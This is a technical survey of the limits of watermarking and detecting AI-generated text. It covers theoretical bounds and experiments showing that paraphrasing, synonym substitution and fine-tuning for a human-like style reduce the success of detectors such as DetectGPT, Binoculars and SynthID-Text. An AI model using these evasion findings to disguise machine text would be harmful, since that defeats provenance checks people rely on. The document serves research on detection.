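Mazor and colleagues are more critical of the scheme in the last row. They argue that because the α scheme works on text written as bits, the entropy it needs per token grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. They also apply their own method to the new code, producing a mark that needs only one bit of entropy in a constant share of tokens and survives a small constant share of arbitrary edits.

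All these guarantees hold for texts that are "long enough", and the proofs rarely turn that phrase into a usable number of words.

### The highest rate of change that any code can survive

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* gives an upper limit on robustness that does not depend on any assumption about computing power. For text written in an alphabet of q symbols, no detector with a low false-positive rate over random keys can reliably find the watermark once an editor may change slightly more than a fraction 1 − 1/q of the text's symbols.

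The proof imagines an editor who ignores the text and writes n symbols at random.

1. Each new symbol happens to equal the old one with probability 1/q. On average, the editor changes a share 1 − 1/q of the symbols.
2. The actual share rarely goes much higher. The probability that it exceeds (1 + δ)(1 − 1/q) is at most exp(−δ²(1 − 1/q)n/3). For 10,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the editor changes more than 52.5% of them less than 2% of the time.
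3. The new string does not depend on the key, so the detector flags it with probability at most f.
4. A detector that survived this rate of change would have to flag nearly all such strings, which is impossible if f is small.

Even a detector loose enough to flag half of all random strings misses about half of the texts that this editor produces. Giving the detector the prompt does not help, because the argument holds for any fixed prompt.

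A simple construction gets arbitrarily close to the limit. The provider outputs a random string that serves as the key, and the detector flags any string that differs from the key in less than a fraction (1 − 1/q)(1 − δ) of its positions. A string written without the key matches it at only about n/q positions, so the detector almost never flags one by accident if the text is long enough. The proof requires n to be much larger than q. The provider could use such a code only once, but the construction shows that the limit cannot be any lower.

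For bits, q is 2 and the ceiling is one half, so Christ and Gunn's tolerance of any substitution rate below one half is the best possible. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the ceiling is 99.998%. A random 1,000-token text would match the key at 0.02 positions on average, and a detector that flags three or more matches would wrongly flag about one such text in 750,000. In principle, the mark could therefore survive the replacement of 997 tokens out of 1,000. Replacing that many tokens would produce a new text, so this ceiling rarely matters for prose.

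The comparison overstates how much change a watermark in a language model's text can survive, because it assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Mazor and colleagues consider a model that writes "Zero" or "One" at each step with equal probability. An editor who changes at most half of the words can produce at least half of all possible sequences of these two words. Either at least one of those sequences escapes detection, or the detector flags at least half of all random sequences. The limit on the fraction of words changed is therefore again one half, however many other words the vocabulary contains.

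The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for other texts. Suppose the model chooses each token independently, and an editor redraws every token using the model's probabilities. The result is a fresh output that does not depend on the key. A token that had probability p stays the same with probability p, so the expected share of changed tokens equals the text's watermark potential. This share is one half when the model always chooses between two equally likely words, and 18% when one of the two words has a probability of 90%. Real tokens depend on one another, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why the ceiling depends on how much choice the model had and not on the size of its vocabulary.

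### A 200-token example

Length often limits detection well before the coding ceiling does. Take the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with half of the vocabulary green at each step, and suppose that 75% of the tokens in a 200-token text are green. The detector expects 100 green tokens by chance and counts 150, so

z = (150 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

An editor then replaces some tokens at random. Each token's green list depends on the previous token, so a token keeps its signal only if neither of the two is replaced. With 30% of the tokens replaced, that happens at 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of positions. Tokens at the other positions are green half the time, as in unmarked text, and z falls to about 3.5 on average. With 50% replaced, only a quarter of the positions keep their signal, and z is about 1.8.

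More text restores the signal, because z grows with the square root of the length. If a share f of the tokens changes, reaching an average z of 4 takes 64/(1 − f)⁴ tokens, which is about 1,024 at f = 50%. A scheme that uses one green list throughout loses only the replaced tokens and needs 64/(1 − f)² tokens. A scheme that computes each token's list from the four preceding tokens loses that token's signal if that token or any of those four changes, and needs 64/(1 − f)¹⁰ tokens.

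| Tokens replaced | One fixed list | List depends on 1 preceding token | List depends on 4 preceding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 10% | 79 | 98 | 184 |
| 30% | 131 | 267 | 2,266 |
| 50% | 256 | 1,024 | 65,536 |
| 70% | 711 | 7,901 | about 10.8 million |

None of these schemes has reached a coding limit at 70%, but few essays are 7,901 tokens long. Longer contexts hide the watermark better because the same context recurs less often, so an outsider sees fewer repeated preferences. Christ and Gunn describe this as an inherent trade-off in schemes that compute each choice from the preceding tokens. Pseudorandom codes avoid it by drawing a fresh codeword for each response.

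### Does edit distance measure what a paraphraser does?

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Golowich and Moitra argue that it is a suitable measure because people typically edit documents in these ways. They expect that even an editor who only wants to improve a text will change a constant fraction of its words.

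Edit distance is a poor guide to how much of a watermark remains. Moving the second half of "Ships avoided the strait because pirates had seized two tankers" to the front gives "Because pirates had seized two tankers, ships avoided the strait". This takes eight word edits in a ten-word sentence, but it keeps every word and eight of the nine pairs of neighbouring words. A green-list detector that ignores punctuation and capitals therefore loses almost none of the watermark.

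The same number of edits can also have very different effects on detection. In the 200-token example, replacing 100 tokens at random leaves a z of 1.8. Replacing the first 100 instead leaves 3.5, or 5.0 if the detector scores only the untouched half. Replacing every second token breaks every pair, and z drops to about zero. A proof that covers worst-case edits has to allow for this last pattern, which partly explains why such proofs guarantee detection only at edit rates much lower than those watermarks survive in tests with random edits.

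Edit distance does not track meaning either. Deleting "not" is a single edit and reverses a claim, while a faithful paraphrase can replace most of the words. A paraphraser chooses each new word to fit its context and often recasts whole sentences, so its changes are neither random nor independent. The theorems for arbitrary edits cover such changes only up to their fixed share, and preserving meaning does not require a paraphraser to stay below it. The mismatch is sharper in images. In the experiments in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, a slight crop and resize flipped about half of the signs that carried a watermark, while the picture looked almost the same.

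Kuditipudi and colleagues tested their watermark against rewording as well as random edits. In 50-token texts from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the mark remained detectable after machine translation into French or Russian and back. It was harder to detect in text from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, whose answers had less entropy. Even without edits, only about 25% of Alpaca-7B's responses, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, reached a p-value of 0.01. The mark was also less robust to some automated paraphrasing. Detection therefore depends on the entropy of the original text as well as on how much the text is changed.

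Supporters of bounded guarantees do not claim to stop a determined rewriter. Christ and colleagues accept Zhang and colleagues' result on this point, so they limit their proofs to a bounded number of edits. Kuditipudi and colleagues want removing the mark to take about as much effort as producing the text without the marked model. Golowich and Moitra have in mind a news editor who polishes an AI-written article without thinking about the watermark, or a student who asks a chatbot for an essay just before the deadline.

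## The view that the limit lies in what the transformation must preserve

Edit distance does not track meaning, so another line of work starts from what the transformation must preserve. A watermark survives if it depends on something the rewriter must preserve, but a good enough rewriter can remove a watermark that depends only on things it may change. Information theorists studied this trade-off for compression and hidden messages long before language models existed.

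### What a compressor may discard

A lossy compressor stores part of the original X and rebuilds an approximation Y. Its users set a limit D on the average distortion, a number that measures how far Y strays from X. The rate–distortion function, which goes back to Claude Shannon, gives the least information about X that any approximation within the limit can contain:

R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all channels from X to Y with average distortion at most D

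The compressor is free to discard everything else. For fair coin tosses, let D be the share of tosses that the approximation gets wrong. Then R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits per toss, where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. (A bit is 0.69 nats.) If 10% of the tosses may be wrong, R is 0.53, so 1,000 tosses shrink to about 531 bits. For values that follow a bell curve with variance σ², and D as the mean squared error, R(D) is ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit per value cuts the error to a quarter. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, use this formula to estimate how closely a forger with a different image model can copy a provider's watermark.

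The distortion measure determines what the compressor can discard. If the measure ignores differences too fine to see, the compressor can drop them along with any watermark hidden there. O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998), in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, showed that the best attack on hidden information corresponds to optimal data compression, which keeps only what the distortion limit requires.

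### A game between a hider and an attacker

In 1980, Gel'fand and Pinsker studied how to send a message over a noisy channel whose random state the sender can see but the receiver can't. As *Capacity and Random-Coding Exponents for Channel Coding with Side Information* recounts, researchers noticed in the late 1990s that hiding a message in a picture is nearly the same problem. The picture, called the host, corresponds to the channel's state.

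O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, added an adversary and limits on distortion. The hider turns the host S into a marked version X, with an average distortion of at most D1. The attacker turns X into Y, with an average distortion of at most D2. The decoder sees Y and a key K that it shares with the hider, but usually not the host. The largest amount of information per symbol that the hider can get through is

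C = max over hiders, min over attackers, of I(U; Y | K) − I(U; S | K)

U is the codeword that the hider aims for. The first term is the information about U that the decoder can recover after the attack, and the second is the amount lost because the hider must choose a codeword that fits the host.

Suppose the host is a string of fair coin tosses, and distortion is the share of flipped bits. For this case, Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, give the capacity as

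C = h(D1) − h(D2)

If the hider may flip 30% of the bits and the attacker 10%, C is 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 bits per symbol. For a host of 1,000 bits, the formula comes from a count:

1. If the attacker flips 10% of the bits, the decoder can reliably tell apart about 2⁵³¹ codewords.
2. For each message, the hider needs enough codewords that one of them always lies within 300 flips of the host, whatever the host is. That takes about 2¹¹⁹ codewords.
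3. Dividing the first number by the second leaves room for about 2⁴¹² messages.

The exponents are 1,000 × R(0.1) and 1,000 × R(0.3), so the capacity is R(D2) − R(D1). The attacker must leave R(D2) bits per symbol intact, and the hider uses R(D1) of those bits to stay close to the host.

Wang and Moulin state the formula for values of D1 between a threshold and one half. Below the threshold, the hider does better to mark only some of the symbols. The best mixture of marked and unmarked symbols gives a threshold of 1 − 2^(−h(D2)). For D2 = 0.1 the threshold is 0.278, so D1 = 0.3 is just above it. With the same D2, if the hider could flip only 10% of the bits, the formula would give zero, but the mixture would still carry 0.14 bits per symbol. Even if the attacker can flip 40% of the bits, a hider who flips 30% can send about 0.018 bits per symbol. The capacity reaches zero only when the attacker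 may flip half the bits, which is enough to make the string random.

Wang and Moulin also require the marked string to have exactly the same distribution as an unmarked one, so that nobody without the key can detect the mark. This condition resembles the requirement that a watermark be distortion-free, and it does not reduce capacity when the string is a sequence of fair coin tosses.

The theory depends on a distortion measure, and counting flipped bits is not a good one for language. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) groups symbols into classes of synonyms. The hider picks the classes, a fixed random rule picks a symbol within each class, and the decoder reads only the classes. Separate limits apply to how much the hider and the attacker may change the wording and the meaning. Capacity cannot exceed that of ordinary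 hiding if the measure of meaning gives the hider no extra room for change, because the hider has fewer distinct classes than symbols to choose from.

The designer can also choose which changes to permit. In *Authentication with Distortion Criteria*, Martinian, Wornell and Chen study how a reader can recover an authentic version of edited content. Suppose the acceptable edits flip 10% of the bits. If the creator alters 10% of the bits before release, the reader can recover a version that differs from the original in 10% of its bits and that the editor could not influence. If the edits are not acceptable, the reader's decoder is meant to report a failure, unlike a watermark, which should survive as many changes as possible.

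### Generated text has no original

A language model generates its text rather than modifying a host. Wang and Moulin remark that a sender who can choose the cover freely needs no limit on distortion, and this applies to a provider that marks its own model's output. The provider only has to choose among texts that the model could have written anyway. A distortion-free watermark is therefore limited by entropy instead of D1, because the text cannot carry more information about the key than its own entropy. A 200-token text with one nat of entropy per token can carry at most 200 nats.

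The attacker's limit D2 remains, with meaning as the thing to preserve. Let m(x) be the meaning of text x, in as much detail as the rewriter has to keep. An ideal rewriter, like the perfect paraphraser of Falahati and Golab, writes a new text that depends only on m(x). The steps form a chain:

key → marked text → meaning → rewritten text

By the data processing inequality, each step can only lose information about the key, so

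I(key; rewritten text) ≤ I(key; meaning) ≤ entropy of the meaning

The first inequality also holds in the other direction. Anyone can work out the meaning from the rewritten text, so a rewrite that preserves the meaning contains at least as much information about the key as the meaning does. The ideal rewriter reaches this minimum. In rate-distortion terms, if distortion is zero for the same meaning and infinite for any other, R(0) is the entropy of the meaning.

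Under this bound, an attacker who must keep every word has to leave the whole watermark in place. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who needs only an equally good answer to the prompt, and so has to preserve only quality. An ordinary watermark does not influence quality, so in that case the bound on how much of it must survive is zero. Most paraphrasing falls between these cases, and the dispute about whether watermarks can last is partly about what the rewriter needs to keep.

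The bound also shows how much free choice a test needs. Suppose a test flags a share t of rewritten texts, and a share f of the same texts when someone runs it with an unrelated key. Applying the data processing inequality for KL divergence to the test gives

t ln(t/f) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − f)) ≤ I(key; rewritten text)

For a false-positive rate of one in a million and a t close to 1, the left side is about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. At t = 0.5 it is 6.2 nats. After an ideal rewrite, all of these nats must come from choices of content, such as which examples an essay uses or what happens in a story. Each evenly balanced yes-or-no choice supplies 0.69 nats, so reliable detection takes about 20 such choices. A false-positive rate of 1% requires 4.6 nats, or about seven choices.

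The 200-token text has 200 nats in total, and 13.8 nats is 7% of that. Whether content accounts for that much of the free choice depends on the prompt. A request for a short story leaves plenty of choice about content, but a request to summarise a given article may leave almost none.

### The best possible detector for unedited text

Recent work also gives exact limits for text that nobody has changed. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, let the provider design the watermark and the detector together. The detector must flag no more than a share α of human texts, however people write. The lowest possible miss rate for a distortion-free watermark is then

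Σₓ max(P(x) − α, 0)

where P(x) is the probability that the model writes text x. A person might write exactly x, so the detector can flag x under at most a share α of the keys. Text x therefore adds at most α to the detection rate, even if the model writes it more often than that.

In a toy example from the paper, a model has three possible outputs with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and α is 1/4. The first two probabilities exceed α by 1/4 and 1/12, so even the best watermark has a miss rate of 1/3, the sum of these excesses. If the provider may shift the output distribution by a total variation distance of 1/12, it can move that much probability to the third output and reduce the miss rate to 1/4.

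This limit is negligible for long, high-entropy texts. A typical 200-token text with one nat of entropy per token has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, far below any practical α. The limit matters for short or predictable text, where a few outputs have most of the probability.

The watermark and the detector also share a source of randomness, which in practice comes from the key. He and colleagues prove that specially designing the distribution of this randomness does not lower the minimum miss rate below what a suitable fixed distribution allows, but it does allow a simple detector that doesn't need to know the model's probabilities. Their best schemes choose a whole text at once, so a provider would have to adapt them to a model that writes one token at a time.

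Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models*, analyse watermark detection on a single token. If marked and unmarked tokens are equally common, and the provider and detector share a random value with k equally likely settings, then under a distortion-free scheme the detector can classify a token correctly at most 1 − 1/(2k) of the time. This limit is 75% for one shared random bit (k = 2) and 95% for k = 10. They also design a scheme for cases where the detector has only an upper bound on the probability of the most likely token.

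### PASA and worst-case paraphrasing

*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026), published at ICML, extends the exact limit to attacks that preserve meaning. A function f assigns every possible text to one of K classes of meaning, and the attacker can replace a text with any other in the same class. The detector must handle the worst replacement, even if the attacker knows the shared randomness. Similarly, a human text counts as a false positive if the detector would flag any text in its class. Ai and He then look for the watermark and detector that minimize the miss rate, subject to a cap α on the false-positive rate and a limit on how far the model's output distribution may shift.

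For a distortion-free watermark, the answer is the formula of He and colleagues with classes of meaning in place of texts:

minimum miss rate = Σₖ max(P(k) − α, 0)

Here P(k) is the probability that the model's output falls in class k. The proof follows the same reasoning, since each class can add at most α to the detection rate. The best scheme has two steps:

1. The key selects a target class, choosing class k with probability P(k) or α, whichever is smaller. Any remaining probability goes to an "overflow" result.
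2. If the key selected a class, the model writes a text from that class in its usual proportions. In the overflow case, it writes from the classes whose probability exceeds α, in proportion to the excess, and the text carries no detectable mark.

The detector flags a text if it belongs to the target class. It ignores the wording, so an attacker who knows the shared randomness has no advantage over an ideal rewriter who doesn't.

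The exact formula is stricter than the bound in nats. Suppose a prompt leaves ten balanced yes-or-no choices of content, giving 1,024 equally likely meanings. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, no scheme can catch more than 0.1% of the rewritten texts. At a rate of 1%, the formula imposes no limit. High entropy does not guarantee detection. If a model gives the same standard content half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 10¹⁵ alternatives, the entropy of the meaning is about 18 nats, well above the 13.8 nats that correspond to a false-positive rate of one in a million. A detector with that rate still misses half of all outputs.

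The working version of PASA applies the idea to single tokens. Ai and He use a text-embedding model to sort the vocabulary into four clusters of related tokens. Before each token, the key and the clusters of the three preceding tokens determine a random target cluster, with α set to 0.4 for each token. The detector uses a small language model to estimate the cluster probabilities, recomputes the targets and counts how many tokens match. If the four clusters are equally likely, every marked token matches, compared with 25% of unmarked ones. If one cluster has a probability of 90% and another has the remaining 10%, 50% of marked tokens and 37% of unmarked ones match, so predictable passages contribute little to detection.

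The theorem's guarantee does not cover this version. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of the text but can change the tokens' clusters and even the number of tokens. The evidence that PASA withstands paraphrasing therefore comes from experiments, which used news text of 200 to 300 tokens from Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model. The table shows the share of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

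| Change to the text | PASA | Green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced by the model T5-Large | 93% | 74% | 94% |
| Words replaced by the larger T5-XXL | 80% | 68% | 87% |
| Paraphrased, no reordering | 59% | 48% | 41% |
| Paraphrased, some reordering | 57% | 36% | 30% |
| Paraphrased, heavy reordering | 54% | 31% | 12% |

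PASA had the advantage against DIPPER, the paraphraser that Krishna and colleagues built, but the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues did slightly better against simple word replacement. The paper's running text gives somewhat different PASA detection rates for the three paraphrasing tests (56%, 58% and 59%), but by either set of figures PASA missed more than 40% of the paraphrased texts. These tests are also easier than the theorem's worst case, because DIPPER does not search for the most damaging rewrite.

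Ai and He also tested SynthID-Text, the scheme behind Anthropic's watermark. It detected 94% of unedited texts but only 2% after DIPPER heavily reordered them. With a weaker paraphraser, it detected 44%, while PASA detected 91%. These results come from one older model and one configuration, so the deployed versions may perform differently.

Training a model to follow instructions weakened the watermark, as it did in the tests of Kuditipudi and colleagues. When the chat version of Llama-2-13B wrote the text, PASA detected only about 88% of it, even without edits. As with green lists, relying on more preceding tokens also made the watermark more fragile. When half of the tokens were candidates for replacement, using eight preceding tokens instead of three reduced detection from 72% to 15%.

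### Detecting, naming and locating have different prices

A provider might want to know which user generated a text, or which part of a document came from its model. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) works out how much text each task needs.

Detection chooses between two possibilities, so the amount of text it needs does not depend on the number of users. Identifying one of N equally likely users requires ln N nats of information, which is 13.8 nats for a million users and 20.7 for a billion. By the data processing inequality, the text must contain that information. A watermark that shifts the model's next-token probabilities supplies at most Δ nats per token, where Δ is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the marked and unmarked probabilities. A distortion-free watermark supplies at most h nats per token, where h is the entropy rate.

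| Task | Tokens needed if the mark shifts probabilities by at most Δ | Tokens needed if the mark is distortion-free |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the mark | about 1/Δ | about λ/h for a false-positive rate of 2^(−λ) |
| Name one of N users | at least about ln N/Δ | about ln N/h |
| Read a hidden message of ℓ bits | at least about ℓ/Δ | about ℓ/h |

The entries omit constant factors. For the Δ column, Li, Gao and colleagues prove that the minimum lengths for naming and reading are also sufficient when the source is regular enough. For other sources this is a conjecture.

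At some text lengths, a provider can tell that a text carries its watermark but not which user generated it. With Δ = 0.01 and a million users, any method of naming the user behind a 500-token text is wrong at least 58% of the time. In an experiment with a green-list watermark on the small model GPT-2, detection was nearly perfect after about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. The length needed to name the right user half the time rose from 16 tokens for 256 users to 61 tokens for 268 million.

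For distortion-free watermarks, Li, Gao and colleagues prove that (ln N)/h tokens are necessary and sufficient, up to small corrections, to identify one of N users from text with h nats per token. In their method, each user has a random key that, together with the prompt and the model, determines the text. The provider looks for a key that reproduces the text token for token, and names that key's user only if the text's surprisal, −ln P(x), is greater than ln(N/δ). An innocent user's key then reproduces the text with probability below δ/N, so the chance of accusing anyone innocent is below δ. For a billion users and δ = 1%, the threshold is 25.3 nats, which takes about 25 tokens at one nat per token and 250 at a tenth of a nat.

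The surprisal threshold matters because some texts are so predictable that many keys produce them. Naming any user whose key matches would require about 1.6 times as many tokens for the same protection, according to measurements on three small language models.

Identifying the user and carrying a message both use up the limited information that the text holds about the provider's secrets. If the text holds 20 nats, identifying one of a million users takes 13.8 and leaves 6.2, enough for a message of about nine bits.

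Locating the mark depends on where the evidence lies as well as on how much there is. Li, Gao and colleagues consider watermarks that change content only near the marked positions, as many image and audio marks do. A detector that sees only a passage with no marked position has no evidence of the mark. To be detectable in every 100-token passage of a 10,000-token text, a mark therefore has to touch about 100 positions, spread throughout the text. Identifying which of 100 such passages someone has cropped takes another ln 100 = 4.6 nats from the passage itself, which at Δ = 0.05 is at least 92 tokens, assuming the passages are independent.

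Editing affects these results differently:

| Result | Changes to the content that it covers |
|---|---|
| Hiding capacity of O'Sullivan and Moulin | Symbol-by-symbol attacks within an average distortion D2, on an existing host |
| Detection limits of He and colleagues and Tsur and colleagues | None |
| Theorem of Ai and He | Any rewrite that stays in the same class of meaning |
| Working version of PASA | No guarantee, only the tested paraphrasers and word replacements |
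| Minimum lengths for naming and reading in *Watermark Forensics* | Any edit made without the key |
| Method for naming users in *Watermark Forensics* | None |

The minimum lengths still apply after editing because an editor without the key cannot add information about the user. The naming method fails if a single token changes, since the right key no longer reproduces the text. It is an open problem whether a method that tolerates edits could also work with about ln N/h tokens. Such a method may need more, because it could not rule out other keys by requiring an exact match.

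After an ideal rewrite, the limit depends on the entropy of the meaning instead of the entropy of the text. Identifying one user among a billion then requires 25.3 nats, or about 37 balanced yes-or-no choices of content, compared with 20 for detection at a false-positive rate of one in a million. A provider might therefore be able to recognise a thoroughly reworded story as its model's work even when the story contains too little information to identify the user.

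## Does rewriting make machine text human-like, or only like the rewriter?

Even an ideal rewriter that keeps only a text's meaning must choose words, and those choices have their own statistical patterns. If it chooses words as people do, rewritten machine text resembles human writing, and a detector without a watermark has little evidence to use. Otherwise, the text may no longer resemble the original model's output but still differ from human writing.

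In the bound TV(KM, KH) + TV(KH, H), the first term measures how distinguishable machine text and human text remain after both are rewritten, and the second measures how far rewriting shifts the distribution of human text. Experiments can give lower bounds on both terms, because a detector's true positive rate cannot exceed its false positive rate by more than the total variation distance between the two groups it is separating.

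### Detectors that point the wrong way

The best-known evidence that paraphrasing defeats detection is from 2023, when Sadasivan and colleagues reported that DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 25.2%. They had GPT-2 Medium write 1,000 passages of about 300 tokens each, modelled on news articles, and a small paraphraser reworded them sentence by sentence. The 2025 version of the paper still gives 25.2% in its introduction, but gives 59.8% after a single paraphrase in its account of the experiment. The lowest scores came from paraphrasing each passage ten times and keeping the version the detector rated most human, which requires access to the detector.

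At an AUROC of 25.2%, the human text gets the higher score about three quarters of the time, so reversing the score gives an AUROC of about 75%. Under Sadasivan and colleagues' upper bound on AUROC, that requires a total variation distance of at least 0.29 between the human and paraphrased text. The paraphraser therefore moved machine text past human text on the detector's scale, but a difference between them remained.

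Two simpler detectors in the same experiment show more clearly that the paraphraser left a detectable trace. One scores a text by its probability under a language model. Its AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.171 after one paraphrase, but reversing its scores would give 0.829. The other uses the entropy of the model's predictions, and its AUROC rose from 0.617 to 0.916. At a 1% false-positive rate, the entropy detector caught 2.6% of the original machine texts and 41% of the paraphrased ones.

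Reversing a score has limited practical use because the reversed score fails on untouched machine text, so whoever runs the detector has to know that the text has been paraphrased. An AUROC of 75% is also weak where false accusations matter. If the scores for human and machine text followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 8% of machine texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

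Reversed scores still appear in recent work. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested detectors based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Detectors that scored surprising text as machine-made did worse than chance, because the answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B were more predictable than the human ones. Reversing the scores raised the AUROC to about 0.91.

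### The same rewriter for both kinds of text

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, collected 1,800 English texts of 150 to 500 words from news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote that new text, and rewrote the human original. The models were told to rewrite in different words while keeping the meaning and approximate length. Perrone and Romano then measured how much text each detector flagged at a threshold that flagged 1% of the original human texts.

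| Detector | Machine text | Machine text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Fast-DetectGPT is a quicker version of DetectGPT, and RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphraser. Two older classifiers caught less than 3% of each kind of text.

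Much of the evidence of origin survived one rewrite. At the same threshold, Binoculars flagged 83% of the rewritten machine texts and 15% of the rewritten human ones, so the total variation distance between the two groups was at least 0.68 on average. The rewriters also added detectable traces of their own. Fast-DetectGPT separated rewritten human text from untouched human text with an AUROC of 0.874, which requires a distance of about 0.5, even though fewer than a third of the rewritten texts crossed the strict threshold.

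At a rate of 15–31%, the detectors missed most of the text that a machine had processed. But if they are meant to determine who wrote the text, they wrongly flagged up to 31 times as many human authors as the threshold allowed.

The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from authorship, because the models changed human text far more than their own (a normalised edit distance of 0.60 against 0.35) and the machine texts shared only a topic with the human ones. Some researchers use this difference in edit distance to detect machine text. They ask a model to rewrite a text and treat few changes as a sign that a machine wrote it.

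*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, October 2026) showed how much a result can depend on which texts the researchers alter. The main test used 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from eight fields, with 11 generators ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. DIPPER, the paraphraser of Krishna and colleagues, reworded both the human and the machine documents once. Each of nine detectors was set to flag 1% of the unaltered human documents. The table shows four of the detectors.

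| Detector | Machine text flagged, untouched | Machine text flagged, paraphrased | Human text flagged, paraphrased | AUROC, nothing paraphrased | AUROC, only machine text paraphrased | AUROC, both paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 14% | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (with GPT-Neo) | 69% | 59% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 3% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
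| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 7% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Paraphrasing only the machine text raised the AUROC of five of the nine detectors, much as the toy rewriter makes text easier to detect by inserting the telltale feature 95% of the time. But all nine detectors caught fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. The paraphraser made the machine texts' scores more uniform, which improves their average ranking but can leave fewer of them above a strict threshold.

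When Shill and Nandi paraphrased the human documents too, the gains disappeared. They also tried other changes on this collection and a second one. Altering only the machine text raised the AUROC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and change, but none gave a significant gain when both classes were altered. In the second collection, translating machine text into another language and back raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.921 to 0.956. Translating both classes lowered it to 0.554, and RADAR flagged 37% of the translated human documents, so its apparent improvement came from recognising translation.

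Shill and Nandi also tested having the detector paraphrase every document itself and score the paraphrases, reasoning that someone can craft a text to evade a detector but can't control how a paraphraser rewrites it. They used 100 human and 100 machine documents, with five paraphrases of each. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 on the documents to 0.81 on the paraphrases. For machine documents that someone had already paraphrased, it fell from 0.96 to 0.77.

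After one pass of paraphrasing, the average score of machine text fell from 4.56 to −0.50, and that of human text fell from −0.24 to −1.68. The gap shrank by three quarters, so most of the evidence this detector used was gone. An AUROC of 0.81 still implies a distance of about 0.38 between the two sets of paraphrases. Shill and Nandi conclude that a paraphraser's output reflects the paraphraser, but this experiment also offers some support for the view that rewriting makes machine text human-like, because the paraphrased machine text scored slightly more human on average than the untouched human text.

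Some changes don't add a machine style of their own. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the share of machine texts that Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 30%, and detectors of its type flagged almost no altered human text. Detection by RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier fell much less. Unpredictable synonyms can fool a detector that relies on predictable wording, but some other detectors can still identify the text as machine-written.

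### Light and heavy rewriting

How strongly a rewriter changes the text also matters. In the March 2026 benchmark, Baidya and colleagues took 200 machine answers from each of two question-and-answer collections and had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rewrite them twice. The first round varied the sentence length and made the tone less formal. The second removed lists and formal transitions and allowed small grammatical slips. The researchers then used five classifiers, which they had trained on human and ChatGPT answers, to distinguish the results from 200 untouched human answers from the same collection.

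Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of ten combinations of classifier and collection. The exception in Baidya and colleagues' table is DistilBERT, which fell from 0.990 to 0.951 on one collection, although they write that the AUROC rose in every case. After heavy rewriting, every AUROC was lower than after light rewriting, and eight of the ten were below their original values. RoBERTa dropped only from 0.990 to 0.962 on the collection that resembled its training data, while DistilBERT dropped to 0.857.

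These figures don't show how the detectors would perform at a low false-positive rate. Baidya and colleagues counted a text as detected if its score exceeded 0.5, and one classifier gave the human answers in one collection an average score of 0.85. They also left the human answers unchanged, so some of the gain from light rewriting could come from the small model's own style, as they suggest.

### Habits that training can remove

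The gap that Xu and colleagues found between base and instruction-tuned models suggests that detectors mostly pick up traits that come from assistant training. In one test, they had Llama-3-8B continue the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages, then ran two commercial detectors on the continuations.

| Model | Average human probability, GPTZero | Average human probability, Pangram |
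|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 30.3% | 17.1% |

Further training of the tuned model on ordinary web text restored much of the human appearance of its output, although nobody had optimised it against a detector. So the telltale patterns aren't permanent in language models, and a rewriter without them might not add them to a text. Xu and colleagues tested this by lightly training models on human-written passages and using them to rewrite text for ten rounds. With each round, detectors rated the text as more human, for open models of many sizes, but its meaning gradually drifted.

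Shill and Nandi's results fit this account. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.43 on text that MPT, an older open model, produced by random sampling. That gap is three times as large as the drop in AUROC from the most harmful change to the text.

But when Xu and colleagues applied the same training to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano through the company's fine-tuning service, repeated rewriting lowered the human scores. They suspect that the service preserves or adds some of the assistant training, but they could not check this. Average human probabilities also don't measure how many texts the detectors would catch at a chosen false-positive rate.

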